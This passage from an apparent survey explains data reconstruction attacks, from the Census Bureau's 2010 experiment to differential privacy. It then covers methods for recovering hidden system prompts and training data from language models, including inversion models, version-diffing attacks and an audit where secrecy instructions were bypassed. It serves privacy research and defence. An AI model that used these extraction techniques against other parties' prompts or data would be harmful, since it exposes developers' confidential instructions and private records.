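The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on a far larger scale, using its own tables from the 2010 census. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published account.

The Bureau had protected the 2010 data mainly by swapping the locations of some households. It still considered the swapped records too sensitive to release in full, so it published individual records only for a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it published tables from the same swapped records for single census blocks, some of which had only one resident. Altogether it released more than 150 billion statistics.

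In the simplest cases, anyone can turn these tables back into a record by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was White, another that he was male and aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues wrote the tables as equations and used commercial software to find whole numbers that satisfied them. They tried to recover the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 308.7 million people from 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

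Several sets of records might fit the same tables, so the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one solution was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can do this calculation with published data alone, and so can tell which blocks have only one solution. Across the whole country, no more than 20.1% of records could differ between solutions. Adding tables reduces the uncertainty. With two fewer sets of tables, the blocks with only one solution held 83 million people.

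The certainty applies to the swapped records, which sometimes differ from people's real answers. When the researchers compared the reconstructed records with the original responses, 91.9% matched using age bands and 46.6% matched using exact age.

Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers simulated an attacker's next step. They matched the records by block, sex and age to lists of named people, then inferred each person's race and ethnicity. One list came from commercial data the Bureau had bought around 2010, much of which disagreed with the census. The other used accurate details from the census itself, to represent a better-informed attacker.

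### Could the matches be chance?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) challenged an earlier version of this work in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. It had not compared this figure with the match rate that guessing would achieve.

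Ruggles and Van Riper made the comparison by filling 10,000 imaginary blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern, then drawing random combinations of age and sex. In 52.6% of cases, someone in the block matched. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected match rate of 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure. Ruggles and Van Riper also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where chance matches are more likely, than in small ones, where reconstruction should work best. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* later reached a similar conclusion using real 2010 census data.

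Abowd and colleagues object to how the simulation counted matches. It let one person in a block match any number of guesses, whereas the Bureau's later analysis lets each real record match only once. But their main reply is about what an attack has to achieve.

They give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can infer that she is White and will almost certainly be right. The inference would be just as good if she had never filled in the form, so it reveals nothing about her own answers. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about medical research. A study that shows smoking causes cancer lets people infer something about every smoker, including those who took no part. The research is meant to find such facts, and a definition of privacy that ruled out these inferences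 would rule out statistics. Theorists therefore count an inference as an attack only if it depends on the person's own record being in the data.

Guessing a block's most common race relies on this kind of general fact, so it works well only for people who resemble their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked separately at a vulnerable group: people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and who lived in a block with only one possible solution. The table gives the percentage of attempted inferences about race and ethnicity that were correct.

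| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Vulnerable group, commercial list | Vulnerable group, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the national figures, where simple guessing does about as well as reconstruction, and better with the commercial list. Chance cannot explain the results for the vulnerable group, but that group is small. With the accurate list, it contained about 3.4 million people, and the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million of them, less than 1% of the population. With the commercial list, the number was 560,000.

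*Escalation of Commitment (2024)* renewed the criticism with the example of a hypothetical block containing ten women aged 22 to 24, all White and not Hispanic. Linking one of the ten records to one of the ten names is arbitrary, and the paper argues that close to 80% of the Bureau's matches are random and unprovable in this way. The objection further weakens the Bureau's national totals, but it does not apply to the vulnerable group, whose members are the only people of their sex and age band in their block.

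The two sides also disagree about how much harm an attack would do. Ruggles and Van Riper consider basic census details too easy to find elsewhere for anyone to bother with one. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that other census tables, which they did not test, could reveal whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or a child is adopted.

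### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns the comparison between a world with someone's record and a world without it into a guarantee. Let x and x′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. A method M of answering questions, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

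Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the database's managers choose, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The rule applies in both directions, so one person's record can't raise or lower the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. If the system has a 10% chance of giving an output without someone's record, it has at most an 11.05% chance of giving it with the record. This limit holds even if an attacker knows every other record in the database.

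Managers can achieve this for a count by adding random noise of a suitable shape. One person changes a count by at most one, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide the change. At ε = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 people on average, which would ruin a count for a single street but hardly affect a study of 100,000 smokers.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack with the accurate list. Of their inferences about the vulnerable group, 21.8% were correct, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all households gave much less protection, and 77.9% of the inferences were still correct.

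For this protection, the Bureau adds noise to every statistic for places below state level, which Ruggles and Van Riper expect to make the data significantly less useful for social, economic and health research. Abowd and colleagues maintain that the figures remain accurate enough for redrawing electoral districts, the main use the law requires. The Bureau had committed to the new system before it published the comparison with guessing. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures (2024)* comments that nobody knows how the Bureau would have responded if it had understood the risk correctly at the time.

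### How privacy loss adds up

Each answer from a differentially private system reveals a little about the people in its data, and these disclosures accumulate. Suppose a system answers two questions with separate noise, at ε = 0.1 each. One person's record can change the probability of each answer by a factor of up to e^0.1, so it can change the probability of the pair by a factor of up to e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. The values of ε add up, a property called composition.

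Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the database. The table shows the highest probability the attacker could reach after different numbers of answers, each at ε = 0.1.

| Number of answers | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
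| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and an attacker may learn much less, especially if the questions are mostly unrelated. But after 100 answers, the guarantee no longer rules out the attacker becoming nearly certain.

Managers can instead fix the total ε in advance and divide it among the questions. With a total of 1 and 100 questions, each question gets 0.01, and the noise averages 100 people. With 10,000 questions, the noise averages 10,000 people, which makes the answers worthless in a database of that size. More refined methods need less noise than this simple division, but Dwork and Yekhanin note that the noise must still grow with the number of questions. Otherwise, Dinur and Nissim's attacks would eventually recover the records.

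### Several users as one

Cooperating users can divide the questions in a reconstruction attack, as they can in a differencing attack. In the clinic example, one user could ask about the two groups that contain both Ann and Ben, and another about the other two. Four patients have 16 possible combinations of diagnoses. Each user's answers leave six of these, and neither user can be sure about any patient. If they combine their answers, only one combination remains.

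Theorists therefore treat colluding users as a single user who asks all their questions. A set of answers reveals the same information no matter who asked the questions, so a proof that covers one user with 10,000 questions also covers 100 colluding users with 100 questions each. Dwork and colleagues make this simplification in one sentence, then discuss a single analyst for the rest of their survey.

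Privacy losses also add up when users share their answers. Suppose the managers allow each of 100 users a total ε of 0.1, with separate noise for each. A user working alone can go from 50% to at most 52.5% certainty about whether someone is in the database. If all 100 cooperate, their total ε is 10, and the limit rises to 99.995%. Managers usually cannot tell which users are cooperating, so a guarantee that holds against any group of them has to count everyone's questions together. This is a worst-case assumption, not evidence that users actually share answers.

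## Where a language model resembles a statistical database and where it does not

A reconstruction attack succeeds because several things are true of a statistical database at once. If they were also true of a hidden system prompt, enough replies would give the prompt away. As an argument, the comparison has five premises and a conclusion:

1. One fixed secret lies behind all the answers.
2. The questioner knows how each answer depends on the secret.
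3. The errors in the answers are bounded.
4. Different users can pool their answers.
5. The questioner can check a result.
6. Therefore, enough answers reveal most of the secret.

Dinur and Nissim proved that the conclusion holds for databases when the errors are small enough. Extending it to system prompts is an inference that is only as reliable as its premises.

### Testing the premises

A system prompt is a secret that stays the same until the developer edits it. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) considers applications that automatically place the same system prompt before every user's message. After an edit, as after Flynn's raise in the college payroll, replies depend on a different secret than before, and the questioner may not notice.

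The form of the secret is less certain for a language model than for a database. Someone attacking a database may know that it holds 300 people and one secret bit for each, but an outsider doesn't know how long a system prompt is or what it covers. The number of possible prompts is not the main obstacle, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens, roughly the number of combinations of 300 bits.

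The link between secret and answer is much clearer in a database. Dwork and colleagues write a set of published statistics as

q = Bs/n + e

where s is the list of secret bits, each row of B marks who belongs to one group, n is the number of people and e contains the errors. The attacker knows B, so recovering s means solving a set of slightly inaccurate equations. Even the coefficients of some statistical models fit this form.

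Nobody has an equation relating a system prompt to a model's replies. One sentence in the prompt may affect every reply, while another matters only in combination with a third. Researchers who can run the model can instead calculate how probable a candidate prompt makes the replies they have seen. Otherwise, they can train a second model to guess prompts from replies, using known prompts and the replies to them, as Zhang and colleagues did. Such a model will probably do worse on a hidden prompt unlike those in its training data, though this is an inference.

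The premise about errors does not strictly hold for chatbots. In Dinur and Nissim's model, an attacker can rule out a candidate database if it disagrees with even one reported count by more than the allowed error. A chatbot usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so almost any reply is possible under almost any prompt. A single reply can therefore make a candidate prompt less likely, but it rarely rules it out.

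But this randomness averages out over many replies. Suppose 60% of replies begin with a greeting under one candidate prompt and 50% do under another. In 100 replies, the questioner expects about 60 greetings or about 50, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the count is suggestive. In 1,000 replies, the expected counts are 600 and 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the count is close to conclusive. Diffix had a defence against such averaging, but a chatbot that picks its tokens afresh each time does not.

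Attackers can pool replies from a language model much as they can pool answers from a statistical database. Replies that depend on the same system prompt are evidence about it, no matter who asked the questions. In one scenario that Zhang and colleagues consider, an outsider works from outputs that other people have published. For system prompts, the main complication is likely to be missing context, because a published reply may lack the question that produced it or the earlier messages that shaped it.

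Checking a result is harder with a language model than with a database, where the attacker can test it against the published answers. An outsider with a candidate system prompt can run it on a similar model and compare the replies. A good match is evidence that the candidate works like the hidden prompt on the subjects tested. It is weak evidence that the wording is the same, and no evidence about untested subjects.

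### Prompts that no number of answers can tell apart

This last difficulty is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether the data could ever settle which of two explanations is true. Suppose a questioner is choosing between two candidate prompts, A and B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after N replies are

odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N

where each r is the probability of that reply under A divided by its probability under B. If A and B give the same distribution of replies to every possible question, every r is 1 and the odds never change. A questioner who starts at 50% is still at 50% after a million replies, however cleverly they chose the questions.

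Exact ties of this kind may be very rare. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in language models of the standard design, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from that state. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no identical states. They also recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, using its internal states for every token.

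A chatbot's users see only its text, and two different internal states can give almost identical probabilities for that text. Every r is then so close to 1 that the questioner learns almost nothing from each reply. If the two prompts in the greeting example produced greetings 50.01% and 50% of the time, the questioner would need about 100 million replies to become as confident as 100 replies made them before. The proof shows that the information about a prompt survives inside the model, but it does not show that users can recover the prompt from ordinary replies.

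Even when two prompts are distinguishable, the questioner still has to find the right one. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 texts from each of 100 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they then searched for a prompt that made its texts as probable as possible. The search often produced gibberish that worked much like the original. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gap between the log-probabilities that the two prompts give to the original's outputs. It is zero only if the two prompts have identical output distributions.

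For a prompt asking for a description of how stars form, the gibberish version had a divergence of 4.4. A readable reconstruction by GPT-4, which asked what leads to the creation of new stars, had a divergence of 16.3. The readable version was therefore further from the original prompt in its effects, although a person would judge it closer.

These "evil twins" reproduce the original prompt's function without its wording, but the match is not exact. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a text generated from the original prompt is typically about 80 times more probable under the original than under the twin. A questioner who had both candidates and could calculate these probabilities would soon favour the original. In this case, the search failed to find the original prompt even though the texts contained enough information to distinguish it from the twin.

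A single reply may fit many plausible prompts. *PTP* (2026) trained a model to work backwards from a response to its prompt, and in one example the model generated the exact prompt along with several alternatives of similar meaning. More replies help, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues the improvement stopped at about 64. They had trained their system on 64 replies per prompt, so this limit may come from the system rather than the replies.

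### A rule about one rare subject

A visible reasoning trace could change what is identifiable. Suppose a heating company's chatbot has a rule in its system prompt that it must offer a free inspection, without explaining why, to any customer who mentions a particular discontinued boiler. Prompt A contains the rule, and prompt B is the same without it. For simplicity, suppose the rule has no effect on conversations about anything else.

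A million replies about opening hours and delivery charges would then give an outsider no evidence of whether the rule exists. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the boiler, 10,000 pooled conversations have less than a 10% chance of including one. When the boiler does come up, a single reply that offers a free inspection may be enough to suggest the rule, and the other 9,999 add nothing, so the outsider has to search for the revealing reply. In the database attacks that use random groups, by contrast, about half of all the answers depend on any given person's record, so evidence about everyone accumulates as the answers do.

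Suppose the company now shows users the raw trace. Before answering a question about opening hours, the model might go through its instructions and write that the boiler rule does not apply. The answer is the same as it would be under prompt B, but the trace reveals the rule. In the formula, each reply now consists of a trace and an answer, and a trace that mentions the rule is much more probable under A than under B. If one trace in 1,000 mentioned the rule, 3,000 ordinary conversations would have a 95% chance of producing at least one such trace.

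If the trace never mentions the rule and the rule does not affect it in any other way, every r is still 1 and the trace makes no difference. The same is true if the company shows only a summary that always leaves out the revealing line. These conclusions are inferences from the definition of identifiability. Only measurements on real models can show how often a trace mentions an instruction that the answer does not use.

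### When the prompt contains private records

A prompt that contains private records is almost literally a small database. This can happen with in-context learning, where a developer teaches a model a task by putting worked examples in the prompt. For example, a company might include past customer conversations so that the model can help a new customer. The developer wants to use the examples as a group without revealing any one of them.

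Differential privacy applies directly to private examples in a prompt. Each example takes the place of a record, and ε again sets the strength of the protection. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) describes two main approaches. In the first (Tang et al., 2024), the developer generates artificial examples from the private ones and puts only the artificial ones in the prompt. In the second (Wu, Panda et al., 2024), software divides the private examples among several copies of the prompt. The model answers each copy, and the software counts the answers as votes and adds noise to the counts before choosing an answer.

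Votes discard information, because a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, keep the probabilities instead:

1. The software runs the model once for each example and records the log-probability of every possible answer.
2. It forces each log-probability into a fixed range, from −2 to 0, so that no single example can have much influence.
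3. It adds up the results for each answer.
4. It picks an answer at random, favouring those with higher totals. The value of ε determines how strongly it favours them.

They tested this with eight examples, a small open model called Qwen3-4B and ε = 4. The table shows the percentage of items each method sorted correctly.

| Method | News stories | Encyclopaedia entries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
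| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy voting | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Romijnders and colleagues | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Examples without privacy protection | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

The new method kept most of the benefit of the examples, while voting did no better than using no examples. With 25 examples, voting did almost as well as the new method, because the same amount of noise affects the result less when there are more votes.

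The privacy guarantee behind these results is weak. At ε = 4, one example can change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to about 55, so an attacker who starts at 50% could in principle reach 98% certainty about whether an example is in the prompt. Romijnders and colleagues chose this value to match earlier work and generally prefer 1 or less. On a task of matching images to made-up names, accuracy at ε = 1 was 35.1% with four examples, compared with 89.0% without protection. With 20 examples, it was 78.7%, compared with 89.8%.

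They also tested an attack meant to detect whether a given example was in the prompt. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. On school mathematics problems, the attack scored 93.9 without protection and 53.5 with protection at ε = 1. On news stories, the scores were 60.0 and 52.9. The protection worked against this attack, although a stronger attack might do better.

Privacy losses add up here as they do in a database. Each answer in the table was a single token. A longer reply either uses more of the privacy budget or needs more noise per token, and *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that this makes it impractical to protect images, which can take hundreds of tokens each. Further questions also add to the privacy loss if the system uses the private examples again each time. Artificial examples avoid this because creating them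 uses the privacy budget once, and the developer can then reuse them with no further privacy loss. Koskela and colleagues instead track the total privacy loss for each private example and stop using an example before it exceeds its budget. In their sorting experiments, they set the budget so that the system used each example only once.

In an independent audit, *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) concluded that earlier methods either leaked the information completely or severely damaged performance. They planted a recognisable example in the prompt half the time and tried to tell from the protected output whether it was there. Their success rate rose with ε, as expected from the theory. Instructing the model to keep the examples secret gave no guarantee, and their tests consistently got around such instructions. For the methods based on differential privacy, they examined the output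 immediately after the software had combined the answers, so they saw more than an ordinary user would.

Differential privacy works for examples because the model can do the task almost as well without any one of them, but that does not mean the method could hide an ordinary system prompt. Developers include a rule so that replies will depend on it. Under a strict guarantee for that rule, the chatbot in the boiler example would have to behave almost the same with or without it, which would make the rule useless. This inference from the definition of differential privacy applies to any instruction meant to have a large effect.

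### Comparing two versions of a model

Database theory also fits closely when an outsider compares two versions of a model to learn what data the developer added between them. The training data is the hidden database, and the comparison resembles finding a new employee's salary by subtracting the department's salary total before they joined from the total after.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of this risk in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. For each token in a phrase, they subtracted its probability under the old model from its probability under the new one, then added up the differences. A phrase with a high total probably came from the new data or resembled it.

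In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics added. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. Given only the first word, a search using both models ranked the phrase second, while a search using only the retrained model did not place it in the top 10,000 results. The researchers also planted phrases in the training data and could recover some of them even when they made up only one in a million training tokens.

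The premises hold better here than for a system prompt. The added data are fixed, and the questioner has a good idea of how they affect the answers, because training on a phrase tends to raise its probability. If the model returns its probabilities, the questioner doesn't have to average out random token choices. This comparison is an inference, but Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues classify their method as a reconstruction attack.

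In one respect, a model can reveal more than a payroll total, which merges the salaries of people who join at the same time. When the researchers mixed the planted phrases with a much larger amount of ordinary text and retrained the model from scratch, the scores barely changed. A likely reason is that a model gives every phrase its own probability, so the effects of different additions do not merge into one number.

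The same subtraction can expose data that the developer has removed. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had been retrained without certain passages, which many researchers consider the safest way to make a model forget. It assumed an attacker who had the first half of each deleted passage and wanted the second. On one set of texts, the retrained version of a small model, Phi-1.5, completed 0.4% of the passages exactly, the old version completed 10.1%, and an attack using both completed 22.4%. For the larger Llama 2 model, using both versions raised the rate less, from 38.4% with the old version alone to 43.8%. Asking a company to delete personal data may therefore make that data easier to extract for someone who has kept the old version.

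Later methods need less prior knowledge. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two versions of a model on ordinary web text and ranks the tokens that the newer one makes more likely, without assuming anything about what it learned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that other researchers had trained on invented facts about subjects such as baking and drug approval. Amplifying the difference between each model and its original version recovered at least two specific details, such as names or numbers, from 16 of them. The comparison mattered most for the largest models, which without it averaged 1.82 on a five-point scale, against 3.71 for one of the smallest.

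They also recovered the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, which the trainers had not meant to include. She kept appearing in the output on all five subjects. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, and for four of the subjects, between a quarter and just over half of the documents mentioned her.

All these methods rely on token probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, from both versions. This makes open-weight models the easiest targets, because anyone can keep an old copy. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only the most probable tokens from the updated model reduced the leak without making those results less useful. Training with differential privacy stopped their attack, but it cut the small model's next-token accuracy from about 23% to 12–13%.

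## Recovering a hidden prompt from ordinary answers

The first method for recovering a hidden prompt from a model's outputs also relied on token probabilities. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Language Model Inversion* and called the task by the same name. Their method used only the probabilities of every possible next token immediately after the prompt.

The model uses those probabilities to choose one token, but they also contain information about the earlier text. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

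They then trained a second language model, called an inverter, to turn probabilities into prompts. Their target was Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt produced a list of 32,000 probabilities. They split each list into 42 pieces that the inverter could read as if they were words, and trained the inverter on a collection of more than two million prompts. On new prompts from the same collection, the inverter recovered 27% of the prompts word for word from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version.

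The inverter's mistakes were often in the details. One test prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter produced a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on text alone, giving it one reply per prompt. It recovered no prompts exactly.

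### Using only the text of replies

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from text by using many replies at once. In their system, output2prompt, an encoder turns the replies into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses all the lists to write a guess at the prompt, one token at a time. The encoder reads each reply separately, because relating every token in every reply to every other would take too much memory. With 16 replies, this cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes. But the system recovered 21% of prompts exactly, compared with 25% for a version that read all the replies together.

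For training, the researchers generated 64 replies to each of 30,000 prompts from the earlier collection. Training took four hours on one graphics processor.

The table compares output2prompt with the earlier method on prompts to the chat version of Llama 2, using Zhang and colleagues' figures for both. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Cosine similarity compares the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Both scores reach 100 when the texts are identical.

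| Measure | Earlier method, using probabilities | output2prompt, using text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 26.6% | 21.1% |
| BLEU | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 93.5 | 96.7 |

So output2prompt's guesses were closer to the hidden prompts on average, but fewer were exactly right. In one case, the hidden prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" and the system guessed a question about the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto. This is a functional recovery, since either question would get much the same answer.

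Cosine similarity makes results look better than they are, because even poor guesses score highly. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts after seeing a few examples, it got none exactly right and its BLEU score was 4, but its cosine similarity was 77.9. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) leaves cosine similarity out of its results because scores were so high that they no longer separated good methods from bad ones.

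### System prompts

In these tests the hidden text was the whole prompt, usually a question or a short instruction. System prompts are longer, and an outsider sees their effect only in answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues built a separate inverter for system prompts. They collected the names and descriptions of real applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They trained the inverter on 25,000 of these artificial prompts, each paired with 64 short replies to ordinary questions.

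The researchers tested it on other artificial prompts, on 29 real prompts from the GPT Store and on a public collection of prompts that assign the model a role. They also asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt was likely to produce outputs similar to the original's. GPT-4o estimated this only from reading the two prompts, and the researchers describe its scores as noisy.

| Hidden system prompts | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Judged likely to work similarly |
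|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
| Real, from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |
| Public role prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |

The artificial test prompts came from the same model and template as the training prompts, so the inverter had already been trained on their style. The results for real prompts are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve. Their BLEU score of 6.4 means the inverter recovered little of the wording. Training it further on 50 real GPT Store prompts did not improve these results.

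Verbatim recovery is rare even on artificial prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested output2prompt and several other existing methods on 500 such prompts, with eight replies for each, and none of these methods recovered any prompt exactly.

A recovered prompt can also be badly incomplete and still score well. When the hidden prompts averaged 433 tokens, output2prompt's reconstructions averaged only 204. Their cosine similarity was still 97.4, compared with 97.8 for prompts of about 200 tokens. An incomplete reconstruction may be enough for someone who wants to know what kind of application the prompt creates, but a high score doesn't show that a particular rule was recovered.

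Zhang and colleagues give an example of a rule that output2prompt would miss. A system prompt makes the model a historical analyst, but if the user types a certain keyword, the model becomes a futuristic technologist. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historical analyst instructions. As with the heating company's boiler rule, more replies to questions that don't trigger the rule would not help, unless a visible reasoning trace contained the keyword.

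### Why more replies stopped helping

In a database reconstruction, extra questions keep helping until the attacker has almost everything, as in Cohen and Nissim's simulations. With output2prompt, the guesses improved up to 64 replies and then almost stopped improving, though they were still far from perfect. Going from 64 replies to 256 raised BLEU from 56.8 to 57.7, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.1 on the first figure. Cosine similarity fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.5.

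The limit may come partly from the inverter, which was trained on 64 replies per prompt. But returns would probably diminish with any inverter in this experiment, because all the replies came from running the same hidden prompt repeatedly. This is like asking a database the same question 256 times, which gives the attacker one accurate count when reconstruction needs counts for many different groups.

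The first few replies do help, because comparing them helps distinguish what the prompt asked for from what the model happened to add. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, had GPT-3.5 guess a prompt about start-up ideas. From one reply, its guess included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which appeared in the reply but not in the prompt. With five replies, it left them out. Once such accidental details are gone, another hundred replies help less because the guess has fewer errors to correct.

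A full set of reply probabilities contains much more information than a single count. But two similar prompts may differ mainly in how likely they make some rare wording, and an outsider who sees only text learns about rare wording slowly. A token with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at a given point appears there about once in a million replies. This may also explain why Morris and colleagues could recover prompts exactly from one list of probabilities but not from one reply.

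An outsider investigating a system prompt can vary the question, which is closer to what a database attacker does. The test with 256 replies used hidden user prompts, so there was no question to vary. It shows that a large number of replies is not enough by itself, because 256 samples of the same answer may reveal little more than 64, but it does not show how soon varied questions would stop helping.

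### Inversion since 2025

In the setting Nazir and colleagues studied, more output keeps helping for longer. The earlier probability method used only the probabilities just after the prompt. Their system, PILS, follows the probabilities as the model writes its reply, since part of the prompt may not affect the reply until later. In one example, the inverter could identify the words "felt" and "afraid" in a hidden prompt only after the model had written several tokens.

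Recording every probability at every step would be expensive, but most of the numbers are redundant. At each step, the model calculates a hidden state h, which is a list of D numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights W to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. V is usually far larger than D, so the V probabilities contain only about D numbers' worth of information, and D + 1 of them are normally enough to capture it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this means about 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277. PILS could therefore cover 21 steps with fewer log-probabilities than the earlier method used for one.

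The table shows how often PILS exactly recovered prompts given to the chat version of Llama 2. The coding prompts came from a separate collection, so they were unlike most of PILS's training data.

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | Prompts like the training data | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

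The best earlier methods recovered 23% of the first group and 17% of the second. Doubling the steps from 16 to 32 more than doubled exact recovery of the coding prompts, while quadrupling the number of replies barely improved output2prompt's results. This is probably because a later part of a reply can reflect a new part of the prompt, whereas another sample of the same reply mostly repeats what the attacker has seen. The gains from further steps also level off eventually.

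System prompts were still much harder to recover. PILS had BLEU scores of 7.7 and 10.8 on two public collections of them, compared with 79.4 on prompts like its training data. Nazir and colleagues think this is because developers train chat models not to reveal their system messages. System prompts are also longer, which probably lowers the scores too.

By July 2026, inverters could also recover many short prompts exactly from text. *PTP* trained a model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it, first on text generated by the target and then on 400 prompts with their replies. Given a single reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, it recovered 64.8% of 100 test prompts exactly, while a retrained output2prompt recovered 25.4%. Its average cosine similarity was slightly lower (86.1 against 89.4), which suggests that its wrong guesses were further off. The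 prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the exact recovery rate fell to 17% with replies from the larger Llama 2 chat model.

Other recent methods assume that the attacker has the target's weights, as anyone can for an open model. Ye and colleagues built the target model into their inverter so it could use what the model had already learned about how prompts relate to replies. Their inverter raised BLEU by an average of 4.77 points over earlier methods across nine sets of prompts, and matched those methods with 80% less training data. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used the weights and the model's exact token scores to search for the prompt directly. They recovered ordinary text of up to 17 tokens, and concluded that no existing method reliably recovers an input from output text or scores alone.

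Exact recovery of short prompts has improved a great deal since output2prompt. Results are weaker for system prompts, which are the prompts developers most want to protect.

### Testing for a particular prompt

Testing whether a service is running a particular candidate prompt is easier than recovering an unknown one. This test, called prompt membership inference, is the closest counterpart to a differencing attack because it compares replies to the same questions with and without the candidate prompt.

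The person running the test may be the prompt's owner. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, designed a test for owners who suspect that a competitor has copied their system prompt:

1. The owner puts the same 25 questions to their own service and to the suspected copy, and collects three replies to each from both.
2. Software turns the replies into embeddings and averages them for each question.
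3. For each question, the software measures how similar the two services' averages are.
4. It also measures how similar the owner's replies are to replies from an unrelated prompt in the same field. This is necessary because two correct answers to a factual question will be alike whatever the prompt.
5. It subtracts the second similarity from the first.

In symbols, the result for each question is

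gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A positive gap points towards copying, and the test declares a copy if more than half of the gaps are positive.

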